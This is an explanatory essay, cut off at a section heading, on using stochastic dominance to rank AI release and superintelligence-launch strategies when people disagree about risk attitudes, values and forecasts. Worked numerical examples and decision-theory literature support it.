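# Choosing among AI safety strategies by stochastic dominance when values are contested

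## What has to be compared, and what people disagree about

Stochastic dominance is a method for ranking risky options without settling exactly how good or bad each outcome is. One option dominates another when everyone whose values fall within some broad class must prefer the first. Economists worked out the main tests around 1970, mostly for gambles over money. Investors differ in how much risk they will bear, but nearly all prefer more money to less, and for some pairs of investments that shared preference is enough to rank one above the other.

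Decisions about advanced AI raise the same difficulty more severely, because people disagree about values as well as risk. The central question is whether to launch a very powerful AI system now, delay it, or never launch it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some writers make, because refusing the operation is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and people would go on dying in a world that never built superintelligence (AI that far outstrips human abilities). Bostrom is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom and want a global ban. He concedes that a real launch might be a long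 series of steps, but treats it as a single event to make the choice easier to think about.

### Options as lotteries

Decision theorists describe an option as a lottery, which is a list of its possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a hospital is considering letting an AI system read its scans, and the managers put a 10% chance on the system missing more tumours than the doctors do now, 30% on no change, and 60% on fewer misses. Using the system is then a lottery with those three outcomes. Having the doctors keep reading the scans is also a lottery, with a 100% chance of no change.

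The cumulative distribution of a lottery gives, for each level of outcome, the probability of ending at that level or below. For the AI system, the probabilities are 10% for "more misses", 10 + 30 = 40% for "no change or worse", and 100% for "fewer misses or worse". For the doctors, they are 0%, 100% and 100% (own calculation). To get these figures, the managers had to rank the outcomes from worst to best, but they did not have to decide how much worse one outcome was than another. Most of the appeal of dominance is that it does not require this second judgment.

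The standard theory of rational choice asks for more. It needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it ranks options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers, the expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if one chooses option A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If "wet" has a utility of 0, "dry but carrying an umbrella" 5, and "dry with free hands" 10, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the probabilities and the order of the outcomes stay the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving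 it is now the better choice.

The two sets of numbers give different advice because they place the middle outcome differently between the worst and the best (own calculation). Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the advice, so we can set "wet" to 0 and "free hands" to 1 and call the middle outcome's utility m. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 0.4 and taking it is worth m, so the walker should take it whenever m is above 0.4. With the original numbers, m is 5/10, or 0.5, so the walker should take the umbrella. With the altered ones, m is (4 − 2)/(8 − 2), or about 0.33, so the walker should leave it. A disagreement about launching superintelligence can have the same form, with catastrophe at 0, success at 1, and the world without superintelligence somewhere in between. People who agree on the order of the outcomes and on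 every probability can still give opposite advice because they assign different utilities to the world without superintelligence.

A recognised method for measuring one person's utilities goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If that person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The resulting scale already reflects that person's willingness to gamble, and it doesn't show how their utilities compare with anyone else's. The difference between Amsterdam and Cardiff might be the difference between terrible and wonderful for one traveller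 and between bad and fairly bad for another. Averaging everybody's utilities therefore requires a further assumption about how to match the scales, and people who disagree about AI have no obvious reason to accept the same one.

### Unranked is not the same as equally good

Expected utility theory also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, a person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. It is not clear that reasonable people can always do this, for example when comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic treatment of the theory without completeness in 1962, found the assumption hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021),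 in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote both and consider the importance of allowing for gaps in preferences "beyond dispute".

A partial ordering ranks options consistently but may leave some pairs unranked. Consistency here mainly means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one to the other nor consider the two equally good.

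There is a test for that last condition. Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a somewhat higher salary, would make it better than the musical one, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. Most people do not find that it does, so the careers were not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument: if A+ is better than A, but A+ is not better than B, then A and B are not equally good.

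Not everyone accepts that such gaps are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* covers three main replies. The first is that the careers have a definite ranking, but the chooser doesn't know enough to see it. The second is that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so one of the usual relations holds but it is indeterminate which. The third is Ruth Chang's, who accepts the argument but thinks it reveals a fourth relation, being "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Wang (2025) argues against the first reply in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, using the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Exact forecasts of what he would achieve in each place would not obviously make his choice easier.

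The matter is much simpler for groups. Suppose one member of a committee prefers launching an AI system, another prefers delay, and the committee ranks one option above another only when all its members do. A small improvement to the delay, such as a slightly larger safety budget, leaves the members still disagreeing. The committee's two options were therefore unranked rather than equal, and this follows from the voting rule whatever the truth about vagueness or parity. In practice, a coin toss is a fine way to choose between equal options, and a tiny concession is enough to decide between them, but a committee split on values may stay split after many concessions.

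### Four disagreements about AI

People who disagree about a launch may disagree about how much risk to accept for a given gain. Two people could agree that launching carries a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, agree on what success would be like, and still disagree about whether to launch. Some of the critics Bostrom is answering would consider it wildly irresponsible to take that chance. Under Bostrom's calculation, which counts the remaining lifespan of people now alive, much higher odds are often acceptable. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the result as a case for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, though such a reaction may well combine an attitude to risk with a more pessimistic forecast.

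People may also differ in how much weight they give to lives now, the long-term future, liberty and prosperity. Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who do not yet exist. If all possible future generations count, extinction becomes the main worry, and even a very long delay can be worth the lives lost in the meantime if it makes extinction less likely. Liberty could be threatened both by a global ban on advanced AI, which would have governments policing computing infrastructure and research, and by rapid progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, under rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. People do not agree on how to weigh the loss of a democracy against a cure for cancer, and there may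 be no correct answer.

Moral theory is a separate matter because it concerns what makes an act right. Someone might hold that nobody may gamble with the lives of people who have not consented, however good the odds. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed philosophers around the world for *Philosophers on Philosophy*. Of those who responded, 32.1% accepted or leaned toward deontology (duties and rights limit what one may do for the sake of good results), 30.6% consequentialism (only results count) and 37.0% virtue ethics (the standard is good character). No theory had a majority, even though respondents could pick more than one.

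People also disagree about how likely each outcome is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Less extreme groups are also far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried experts gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and a sceptical group gave 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to 1.

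Of these four disagreements, dominance can bypass the one over risk. If people agree on the order of the outcomes and on the probabilities, a dominant option suits both the cautious and the risk-tolerant. Dominance can only partly bypass disagreement over trade-offs. Two people who weigh liberty and prosperity differently will both rank a free, rich society above an unfree, poor one, but they may disagree about whether "free and poor" is better than "unfree and rich". They then have no common scale on which to draw a cumulative distribution. Differences of moral theory cause the same problem and a further one, since a deontologist can agree with a consequentialist about which outcomes are better and still deny that anyone may bring about the best one by the means proposed. Ordinary dominance cannot bypass disagreement over forecasts, because people with different probabilities are comparing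 different lotteries, and an option that dominates on one forecast may not dominate on another.

This is a serious limit, because most of the disagreement seems to be about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme, and find where opposing arguments split. On existential risk, beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that would remain even if any other were settled), forecasts for 25.7%, current facts for 19.0%, and values for 11.1%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable. The exact shares are only a rough guide, because many of the guests are technologists and they were discussing how dangerous AI is, where probabilities probably matter more than in an argument about what to do.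 Still, a method that dealt perfectly with conflicts of value would leave much of this debate unresolved.

### Statewise dominance

One kind of dominance needs no probabilities. An option statewise dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The hospital's AI system, for example, either has a blind spot for certain tumours or does not. Having a doctor take a second look at every scan the system clears would save lives if there is a blind spot and leave the results the same if there is not. Provided the doctor's time costs nothing, the second look statewise dominates, and the managers can adopt it without any view on how likely a blind spot is or how to weigh lives against money.

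But the hospital has to pay for the doctor's time. In the state with no blind spot, it pays for a check it did not need, so the check no longer dominates. Nearly every safety measure likewise takes money or time and turns out to be unnecessary in some state.

The choice also must not affect which state occurs. Suppose the managers had used "a tumour goes unnoticed" and "no tumour goes unnoticed" as their two states. Skipping the second look saves money in both, so it appears to dominate, but this comparison leaves out the fact that the second look makes unnoticed tumours rarer. For the launch decision, the states should therefore describe what would happen under each choice. A simple version has three states.

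| | Safe whenever launched | Safe only after a delay | Unsafe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | Success soon | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Delay, then launch | Success later | Success later | Catastrophe later |
| Never launch | World without superintelligence | World without superintelligence | World without superintelligence |

Even if everyone ranked success above a world without superintelligence, ranked that world above catastrophe, and preferred success sooner and catastrophe later, none of the three options would be better than another in every case. Launching now is better than delaying or never launching if the system is safe whenever it is launched, and worse than both if it is safe only after a delay. Delaying is better than never launching in both of those cases, but worse if the system is unsafe whether launched now or later.

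Statewise dominance can settle the choice only for someone who rules out some states entirely. A person certain that the system is safe whenever it is launched should launch now, and a person certain that it is unsafe either way should never launch, whatever their attitude to risk. Near-certainty is not enough, because statewise dominance ignores how probable each state is. Someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy still leaves a 1% chance of a good result, which blocks the argument just as a 50% chance would.

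To rank more pairs of options, people have to agree on more. They might share a forecast, which first-order dominance requires along with an agreed order of outcomes, or they might also share a dislike of risk. We can test each added assumption by asking whether everyone who accepts it must prefer the same option, or whether we can describe someone who accepts it and reasonably prefers the other. The question is then which pairs people can rank in this way, and what they must assume to do so.

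## First-order dominance: agreeing only on which outcomes are better

First-order stochastic dominance requires people to share only a forecast and an order of outcomes. One option first-order dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some level. In terms of cumulative distributions, F dominates G when

F(x) ≤ G(x) for every level x, and F(x) < G(x) for at least one level.

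A lower cumulative figure is better, because it leaves a higher chance of ending above level x.

Quirk and Saposnik (1962) gave economists an early statement of the rule in *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*. Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, connected it to the preferences of everyone who prefers a given chance of a better result to the same chance of a worse one. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces versions of the idea back to 1932.

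### Three ways to handle a new system

Suppose a company has built an AI system and can release it to everyone at once, release it in stages to growing groups of users, or withhold it. Its managers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, but they all rank five possible outcomes in the same order and accept the same forecast, which is invented for this example.

| Outcome | Immediate release | Staged release | Withholding |
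|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Serious harm | 6% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Little change | 22% | 25% | 93% |
| Moderate benefit | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Large benefit | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Adding up each column from the top gives the cumulative distributions (own calculation).

| Chance of this outcome or worse | Immediate release | Staged release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
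| Serious harm | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Little change | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| Moderate benefit | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Large benefit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Staged release dominates immediate release because its figure is lower in the first two rows and equal in the rest. The managers can therefore drop immediate release without settling their disagreement, provided they trust the forecast. A one-point difference estimated from a few tests could be sampling error.

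Staged release and withholding are unranked because withholding has the lower figure in the first two rows but a much higher one in the next two. On a graph, their cumulative lines would cross. The lines for immediate release and withholding would also cross, so if staged release were impossible, dominance would not help the managers choose.

### Why every utility function agrees

The rule matters because of a theorem that F gives at least as high a chance as G of reaching each level if and only if F has at least as high an expected utility as G under every increasing utility function. A utility function is "increasing" here if it never assigns a lower number to a better outcome.

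One direction of the proof takes a single rearrangement. Number the outcomes from 1 (disaster) to 5 (large benefit) and write U₁ to U₅ for their utilities. Whatever happens, the result is worth at least U₁. It is worth a further U₂ − U₁ if it reaches level 2, a further U₃ − U₂ if it reaches level 3, and so on up the scale. An option's expected utility is therefore

EU = U₁ + (U₂ − U₁) × P(2 or better) + (U₃ − U₂) × P(3 or better) + (U₄ − U₃) × P(4 or better) + (U₅ − U₄) × P(5)

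None of the gaps between utilities is negative, so an option with at least as high a probability in every term must have at least as high a total. For staged release minus immediate release, the difference is

0.01 × (U₂ − U₁) + 0.03 × (U₃ − U₂)

which is positive for anyone who thinks disaster worse than serious harm and serious harm worse than little change (own calculation). The lecture notes in Princeton's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007) prove the same result for amounts of money on a continuous scale, using integration by parts in place of this sum.

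The other direction needs a utility function that favours G whenever F is less likely than G to exceed some level. The proof in MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* uses a step function that gives 0 to every outcome up to that level and 1 to every outcome above it. An option's expected utility is then its chance of exceeding the level, which is higher for G. In the release example, a manager who cared only about avoiding disaster would withhold the system, since that gives a 99.5% chance of avoiding it rather than 99%. A manager who cared only about getting at least a moderate benefit would choose staged release, which gives a 70% chance rather than 5%.

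Hardly anyone is really indifferent between serious harm and a large benefit, as the first of these managers would have to be. But the disagreement doesn't depend on such extreme values. The Princeton version of the proof makes utility rise steeply where the lines are the wrong way round and very slightly everywhere else, so that every improvement counts for something. For staged release minus withholding, the difference in expected utility is

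−0.005 × (U₂ − U₁) − 0.03 × (U₃ − U₂) + 0.65 × (U₄ − U₃) + 0.30 × (U₅ − U₄)

If all four gaps are equal, staged release is clearly better. If the last three are equal and the first, between disaster and serious harm, is more than 184 times as large as each of them, withholding is better (own calculation). Someone who takes "disaster" to mean human extinction may well put that ratio above 184.

The comparison between staged and immediate release has no such threshold. The proof relies only on the order of the utilities, so the managers can change the gaps between outcomes as much as they like, provided the order stays the same. In the umbrella example, by contrast, changing the middle outcome's utility reversed the advice. Dominance can also apply when people who share a moral theory disagree about risk. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by total welfare, but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia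 of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, expected utility theory allows them to use any increasing function of that total as their utility. Some could therefore be very cautious about welfare and others eager to gamble with it, but all would have to reject a dominated option.

### Relabelling the states

First-order dominance is weaker than statewise dominance because the dominant option can still turn out worse in some states. For example, staged release might turn out worse than immediate release if attackers found a flaw only because the rollout took so long. Preferring an option that could turn out worse therefore needs a justification.

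Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a simple case with two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $4 | $2 |
| Second gamble | $1 | $3 |

The first gamble does not statewise dominate the second, because it pays less on tails. But suppose we swap the second gamble's prizes, so that it pays $3 on heads and $1 on tails. The coin is fair, so the chance of winning each prize stays the same, but the first gamble now pays more on both heads and tails. The swap should not matter to anyone who cares only about the money and the chances of getting it, so they should prefer the first gamble in the original version too.

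The same method works for the release decision (own calculation). We can assign each option's outcomes, from worst to best, to 100 equally likely tickets. Under immediate release, tickets 1 and 2 bring disaster, 3 to 8 serious harm, and 9 to 30 little change. Under staged release, only ticket 1 brings disaster, 2 to 5 bring serious harm, and 6 to 30 little change. Tickets 31 to 100 have the same outcomes under both options. Staged release does better on tickets 2, 6, 7 and 8 and the same on the other 96, so it statewise dominates immediate release under this arrangement.

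*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) sets out the two premises behind this argument. The first is that nobody should choose a statewise dominated option. The second is that only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter, whichever states the outcomes occur in. The second is easier to doubt. Two policies might each carry a 1% risk of one death but endanger different people, and someone might think it matters who they are. Tarsney answers that whatever people care about belongs in the description of the outcome. If it matters who dies, the two deaths are different outcomes, and people have to rank them before they can use the rule.

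I think this answer is logically right, but the more detail people put into the outcomes, the less likely they are to agree on which are better, and the less likely one option is to dominate another.

The table, for example, treats a large benefit as equally good whenever it arrives, but Bostrom thinks sooner is better because people die every day in the meantime. If the managers split "large benefit" into "soon" and "later", immediate release has a 30% chance of the best outcome and staged release has none, so staged release no longer dominates, however short the delay (own calculation).

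### Choosing a dominated option

Tarsney also has a more direct argument, an earlier form of which appears in Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. If someone defends a dominated option by pointing to an attractive feature, then however strongly that feature favours the option, the dominating option is at least as likely to be at least that good. If they instead object to a bad feature of the dominating option, the dominated option is at least as likely to be at least that bad.

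Staged and immediate release offer the same 30% chance of a large benefit, but the chance of disaster is 1% with staged release and 2% with immediate release. A manager therefore can't justify immediate release by citing its chance of a large benefit or the risk of disaster under staged release. Once the outcomes include everything that matters, it is hard to see what other justification the manager could give. This doesn't strictly prove that none exists, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks one does.

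Most theorists who reject expected utility still accept the rule. Two of the best-known alternatives are rank-dependent expected utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Both allow people to be cautious in ways that the standard theory forbids. They replace the chance of reaching each level in the formula above with a weight. A cautious person might, for example, treat a 50% chance as though it were 25%. A higher chance never gets a lower weight, so a dominating option still does at least as well in every term.

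The original version of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, allowed violations of first-order dominance. It weighted the probability of each outcome separately, so splitting the chance of a prize into smaller chances of similar prizes could make a gamble look better. Suppose a person treats a 20% chance as 25% and a 10% chance as 15%, and values money at face value. A 20% chance of $100 then scores 25. A 10% chance of $100 plus a 10% chance of $99 scores 15 + 14.85 = 29.85, although it is plainly worse. Weighting the chance of winning at least each amount instead gives the second gamble 0.25 × 99 + 0.15 × 1 = 24.9, which is below the first (own calculation). Tarsney considers these violations a large part of why cumulative prospect theory, which respects dominance, replaced the original in 1992.

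Some practical rules also violate first-order dominance. Harry Markowitz's approach to investment weighs an option's average return against its variance, which measures how widely the results spread. Unexpectedly good results raise the variance, as bad ones do. Suppose an investor scores options by their average minus a tenth of their variance. A guaranteed $1 scores 1. A 90% chance of $1 with a 10% chance of $101 has an average of 11 and a variance of 900, so it scores −79, although it never pays less than the guaranteed $1 (own calculation). Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2000), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, examine replacing variance with the semideviation, which counts only results below the average.

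The serious challenges to the rule concern special cases. Tarsney lists gambles with no finite expected value and choices between outcomes that people cannot compare, and rejects the challenge in both cases.

### When first-order dominance gives no ranking

An option cannot dominate another if it has a higher chance of the worst outcome. The cumulative probability at the bottom of the scale is just the probability of the worst outcome, so the option fails the comparison in the first row, whatever its chances of better outcomes. Suppose the company improved staged release until it had a 0.51% chance of disaster and a 99.49% chance of a large benefit. It still would not dominate withholding, which has a 0.5% chance of disaster.

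A second test is that an option cannot dominate another if it has a lower chance of the best outcome. Withholding has no chance of a large benefit, so it cannot dominate staged release. Together, the two tests show that the options are unranked, so there is no need to work out the middle of the table. They also suggest that first-order dominance will rarely settle whether to build superintelligence at all. If launching it raises both the chance of extinction and the chance of the best future, even slightly, neither launching nor never launching dominates the other.

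An option that fails the worst-outcome test can still be the better choice. The improved staged release would be better for nearly everyone, and failing the test shows only that a person could disagree without contradicting themselves. Anyone who treats failing it as a reason to avoid the riskier option is adding a judgment about how bad the worst outcome is.

With only two possible outcomes, the rule always gives a ranking. The option with the lower chance of the bad outcome dominates, and options with equal chances are equally good. However, the ranking can depend on where people draw the line between the two outcomes (own calculation). If the managers divide their five outcomes into "harm" and "no harm", withholding comes first with a 2% chance of harm, then staged release with 5% and immediate release with 8%. If they divide them into "benefit" and "no benefit", staged and immediate release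 tie with a 70% chance of benefit, and withholding comes last with 5%. Each division amounts to a step-shaped utility function, which treats all outcomes on the same side of the line as equally good. People who compare options only by the probability of catastrophe are using such a function, with the line drawn at catastrophe.

With more than two outcomes, the rule can fail to rank options even when one seems obviously better. Tarsney compares a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 51% chance of saving ten, where only the number of lives saved matters. The first option saves 500 people on average and the second about five. But the first has a 50% chance of saving nobody and the second only 49%, so the first cannot dominate. Someone who gave 1,000 lives saved barely more utility than ten could prefer the second and still satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Few people have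 values like that, so most people agree on more than the order of the outcomes.

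## Second-order dominance: what agreement on avoiding risk adds

Second-order dominance relies on the general dislike of risk shared by many people who disagree about how much risk to take. One option second-order dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk on a given scale, and better for some of them. Fewer people have to agree than under first-order dominance, so the rule ranks more pairs of options. But people need a common scale that shows how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order.

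Suppose a country can manage automation by AI in two ways. A cautious plan gives its people a living standard of 4 for certain, on a scale that everyone accepts. A bold plan gives them an even chance of 1 or 7. Both plans average 4, and neither first-order dominates the other, because the bold plan is more likely to end below 4 and also more likely to end above it.

### Comparing running areas

The second-order test adds up the area under each cumulative distribution, starting from the bottom of the scale. F dominates G when

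∫ F(t) dt ≤ ∫ G(t) dt, with both areas taken from the bottom of the scale up to x,

for every level x, and the area under F is strictly smaller for at least one. The area up to x is the average amount by which an option falls below x, counting zero whenever it reaches x. The bold plan falls 3 below a target of 4 half the time, so its area up to 4 is 1.5. The cautious plan never falls below 4, so its area is 0 (own calculation).

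| Running area up to level | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bold plan | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Between these levels both areas grow in straight lines, so there is no need to check any others. The cautious plan dominates.

Risk aversion means having a concave utility function, in which each further step up the scale adds no more utility than the step before. By the theorem behind the test, F's running area is no larger than G's at every level if and only if F's expected utility is at least as high as G's under every increasing concave utility function. The Princeton lecture notes prove a version for options with equal averages by integrating by parts twice. Gollier and Kimball (2017), in *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*, give a shorter proof. They start with people who value every improvement equally up to some cap c and not at all beyond it. Such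 a person's utility is the smaller of the outcome x and c, and their expected utility is c minus the running area up to c. If F's running area is never larger than G's, all of these people agree that F is at least as good as G.

Everyone with an increasing concave utility function then also agrees, because we can build any such function by adding capped ones. Suppose a person gets 3 units of utility per step up to level 4 and 1 unit per step from there to 7. This person's utility function is twice the function capped at 4 plus the function capped at 7. The cautious plan gives them 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 and the bold plan 2 × 2.5 + 4 = 9 (own calculation). Conversely, if F's area is larger at some level, a person with a cap at that level prefers G.

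Agreement on avoiding risk can recover rankings that first-order dominance loses. In the release example, dividing "large benefit" into "soon" and "later" stopped staged release from dominating immediate release. Suppose the managers agree to score disaster at 0, serious harm at 40, little change at 60, moderate benefit at 80, a large benefit later at 98 and a large benefit soon at 100. Below a score of 98, the area under the cumulative distribution is smaller for staged release by 0.01 × 40 + 0.03 × 20 = 1 point. Between 98 and 100, the delay adds back only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, so staged release second-order dominates. It would still do so if the managers thought the delay lowered the score of a large benefit by more than 2 points, up to about 3.3 (own calculation).

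### Spreads, noise and the worst scenarios

In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) compared four definitions of what makes one lottery riskier than another with the same average. The riskier lottery might be the safer one with random noise added, the one that every risk-averse person likes less, the one with more probability in its tails, or the one with the higher variance. They proved that the first three definitions are equivalent and that variance can rank lotteries differently.

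They call the basic change a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution to both ends without changing the average. The bold plan is a mean-preserving spread of the cautious one, because it amounts to taking the sure 4 and then tossing a coin to add or subtract 3. When two options have equal averages, one second-order dominates the other exactly when a series of such spreads turns the first into the second. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, found an error in how the original paper constructed the spreads, corrected it, and showed that the conclusions still hold. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gave a simpler construction.

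The Princeton notes show why variance is a poor substitute for second-order dominance. One lottery gives 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances, and another gives 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both average 3, but the variance is 5 for the four-prize lottery and about 5.6 for the three-prize one. Someone who gains 2 units of utility for each unit of prize up to 3, and 1 for each unit above that, prefers the three-prize lottery despite its higher variance. Someone whose utility stops rising at a prize of 2 prefers the four-prize lottery (own calculation), so second-order dominance doesn't rank the two.

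Banks and insurers use another form of the same test, based on expected shortfall, which is the average result over the worst share of scenarios. *On a Stochastic Model of Diversification* (Logvaneva and Tselishchev, 2022) defines it as the average loss in that share. One option second-order dominates another if and only if its average over the worst share is at least as good for every size of share, and better for some. Over the worst half of scenarios, the cautious plan averages 4 and the bold plan 1. Over the worst three quarters, the averages are 4 and 3, and over all scenarios they are equal (own calculation).

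Comparing average losses at a single cut-off can hide a rare, large loss. Suppose one AI system loses 100 in its worst 1% of scenarios and nothing otherwise, while another loses 25 in each of its worst 5%. The first system looks safer over the worst 5%, where the average losses are 20 and 25, but not over the worst 1%, where they are 100 and 25 (own calculation). *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by setting a limit on the average loss at every cut-off. The measure is the smallest amount of capital a firm would have to add to stay within all the limits. When the limits come from a benchmark loss, the measure is closely linked to second-order dominance.

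A more recent result makes it easier to see when adding something to an existing situation makes it worse. Let W be the starting position and Z the gamble added to it. The classic condition for W to dominate W + Z is that Z averages zero or less at each level of W taken separately:

E[Z | W = x] ≤ 0 for every x.

Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, proved that a weaker condition is enough:

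E[Z | W ≤ x] ≤ 0 for every x.

Here Z only has to average zero or less over the cases where W is at or below x. They also proved that whenever one option dominates another, we can write the worse one as the better one plus such a gamble.

A hypothetical hospital saves 10 patients in a normal year and 4 in an epidemic year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A new AI tool would save one more patient in a normal year but two fewer in an epidemic year, because it fails under pressure. The tool does not meet the classic condition, because it helps in normal years, but it meets the weaker one, because its average effect is −2 in epidemic years and −0.5 over all years. Every risk-averse manager can therefore reject it (own calculation).

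A gamble can also fail the weaker condition and still be bad for all risk-averse people. Guan and colleagues give a case with normal distributions in which a large gamble tends to pay out when wealth is low, as insurance does, but adds more variation than it removes.

### The average and the worst outcome

If epidemics came only one year in ten, the tool's average effect would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, a gain of 0.7 lives a year. Having no tool would then no longer dominate, but neither would the tool, because it makes the worst years worse.

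A dominating option cannot have a lower average than the option it dominates, because the group that must agree includes people who are neutral about risk, and they rank options by the average alone. This also follows from the areas, since the total area under a cumulative distribution equals the top of the scale minus the average. Guan and colleagues give an example from insurance, where a policy priced above its expected payout cannot attract everyone in this group. Similarly, a safety measure that costs more than the average loss it prevents does not dominate going without it, though very cautious people may have good reason to want it.

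As with first-order dominance, a dominating option cannot have a higher chance of the worst outcome. Just above the bottom of the scale, the running area is the chance of the worst outcome multiplied by the distance from the bottom, so the option with the higher chance has the larger area there and cannot dominate. *Stochastic Dominance and Absolute Risk Aversion* (Caballé and Esteban, 2002) presents the same point as a requirement that everyone agree with the most risk-averse person imaginable, who gives all the weight to the worst possible outcome.

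It follows that if one option has both a higher average and a higher chance of the worst outcome, second-order dominance ranks neither option above the other. Tarsney's choice between a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 51% chance of saving ten is an example, so a shared dislike of risk does not settle it either. To prefer the second option, a risk-averse person would have to think that the last 990 lives together add less than 2% of the value of the first ten (own calculation). Hardly anyone thinks so, but the class of increasing concave functions includes some that represent this view.

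Many decisions about AI have this form. A more capable system or a faster release often improves the average outcome but raises the chance of catastrophe. Safety measures often reduce that chance at the expense of a somewhat worse average. A later section works through models of when to launch advanced AI, which have the same structure.

Second-order dominance can rank the two options in the release example only if the managers agree on a scale that puts disaster far enough below every other outcome. Staged release then loses its higher average, and withholding dominates it. If the other outcomes are equally spaced, this happens at the ratio of 184 worked out earlier, and below that ratio the options are unranked. No scale lets staged release dominate withholding, however small its extra risk and however large its benefits.

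### The price is an agreed scale

First-order dominance holds under any change of scale that keeps the outcomes in order, but second-order dominance may not. Suppose living standards in the automation example rise with the square root of income, so that levels of 1, 4 and 7 correspond to incomes of £1,000, £16,000 and £49,000. Measured by income, the cautious plan gives a certain £16,000, while the bold plan averages (£1,000 + £49,000)/2 = £25,000, so the cautious plan no longer dominates because its average is lower (own calculation). Two ministers could accept the same forecast and both dislike risk, one in living standards and the other in income, and the test would rank the plans only for the minister who uses living standards.

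As Caballé and Esteban explain, an option that dominates on one scale also dominates on every increasing concave transformation of that scale. For example, a plan that dominates when measured by income also dominates when measured by the square root of income, though the reverse can fail. People with different scales can use the test together if the same option dominates on each of their scales, and this result means that checking one scale is sometimes enough. Suppose one person counts only people now alive, another also counts future generations, and counting future generations only moves extinction further below all other outcomes. This change is concave, so any option that dominates for the first person also dominates for the second (own calculation). The argument no longer works if counting future generations also widens the gaps between good outcomes.

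The common scale cannot be utility as measured by the method of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because that method makes everyone risk-neutral in utility by definition. The scale has to measure something else, such as lives, income or welfare, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about which of these matters.

### Changing who has to agree

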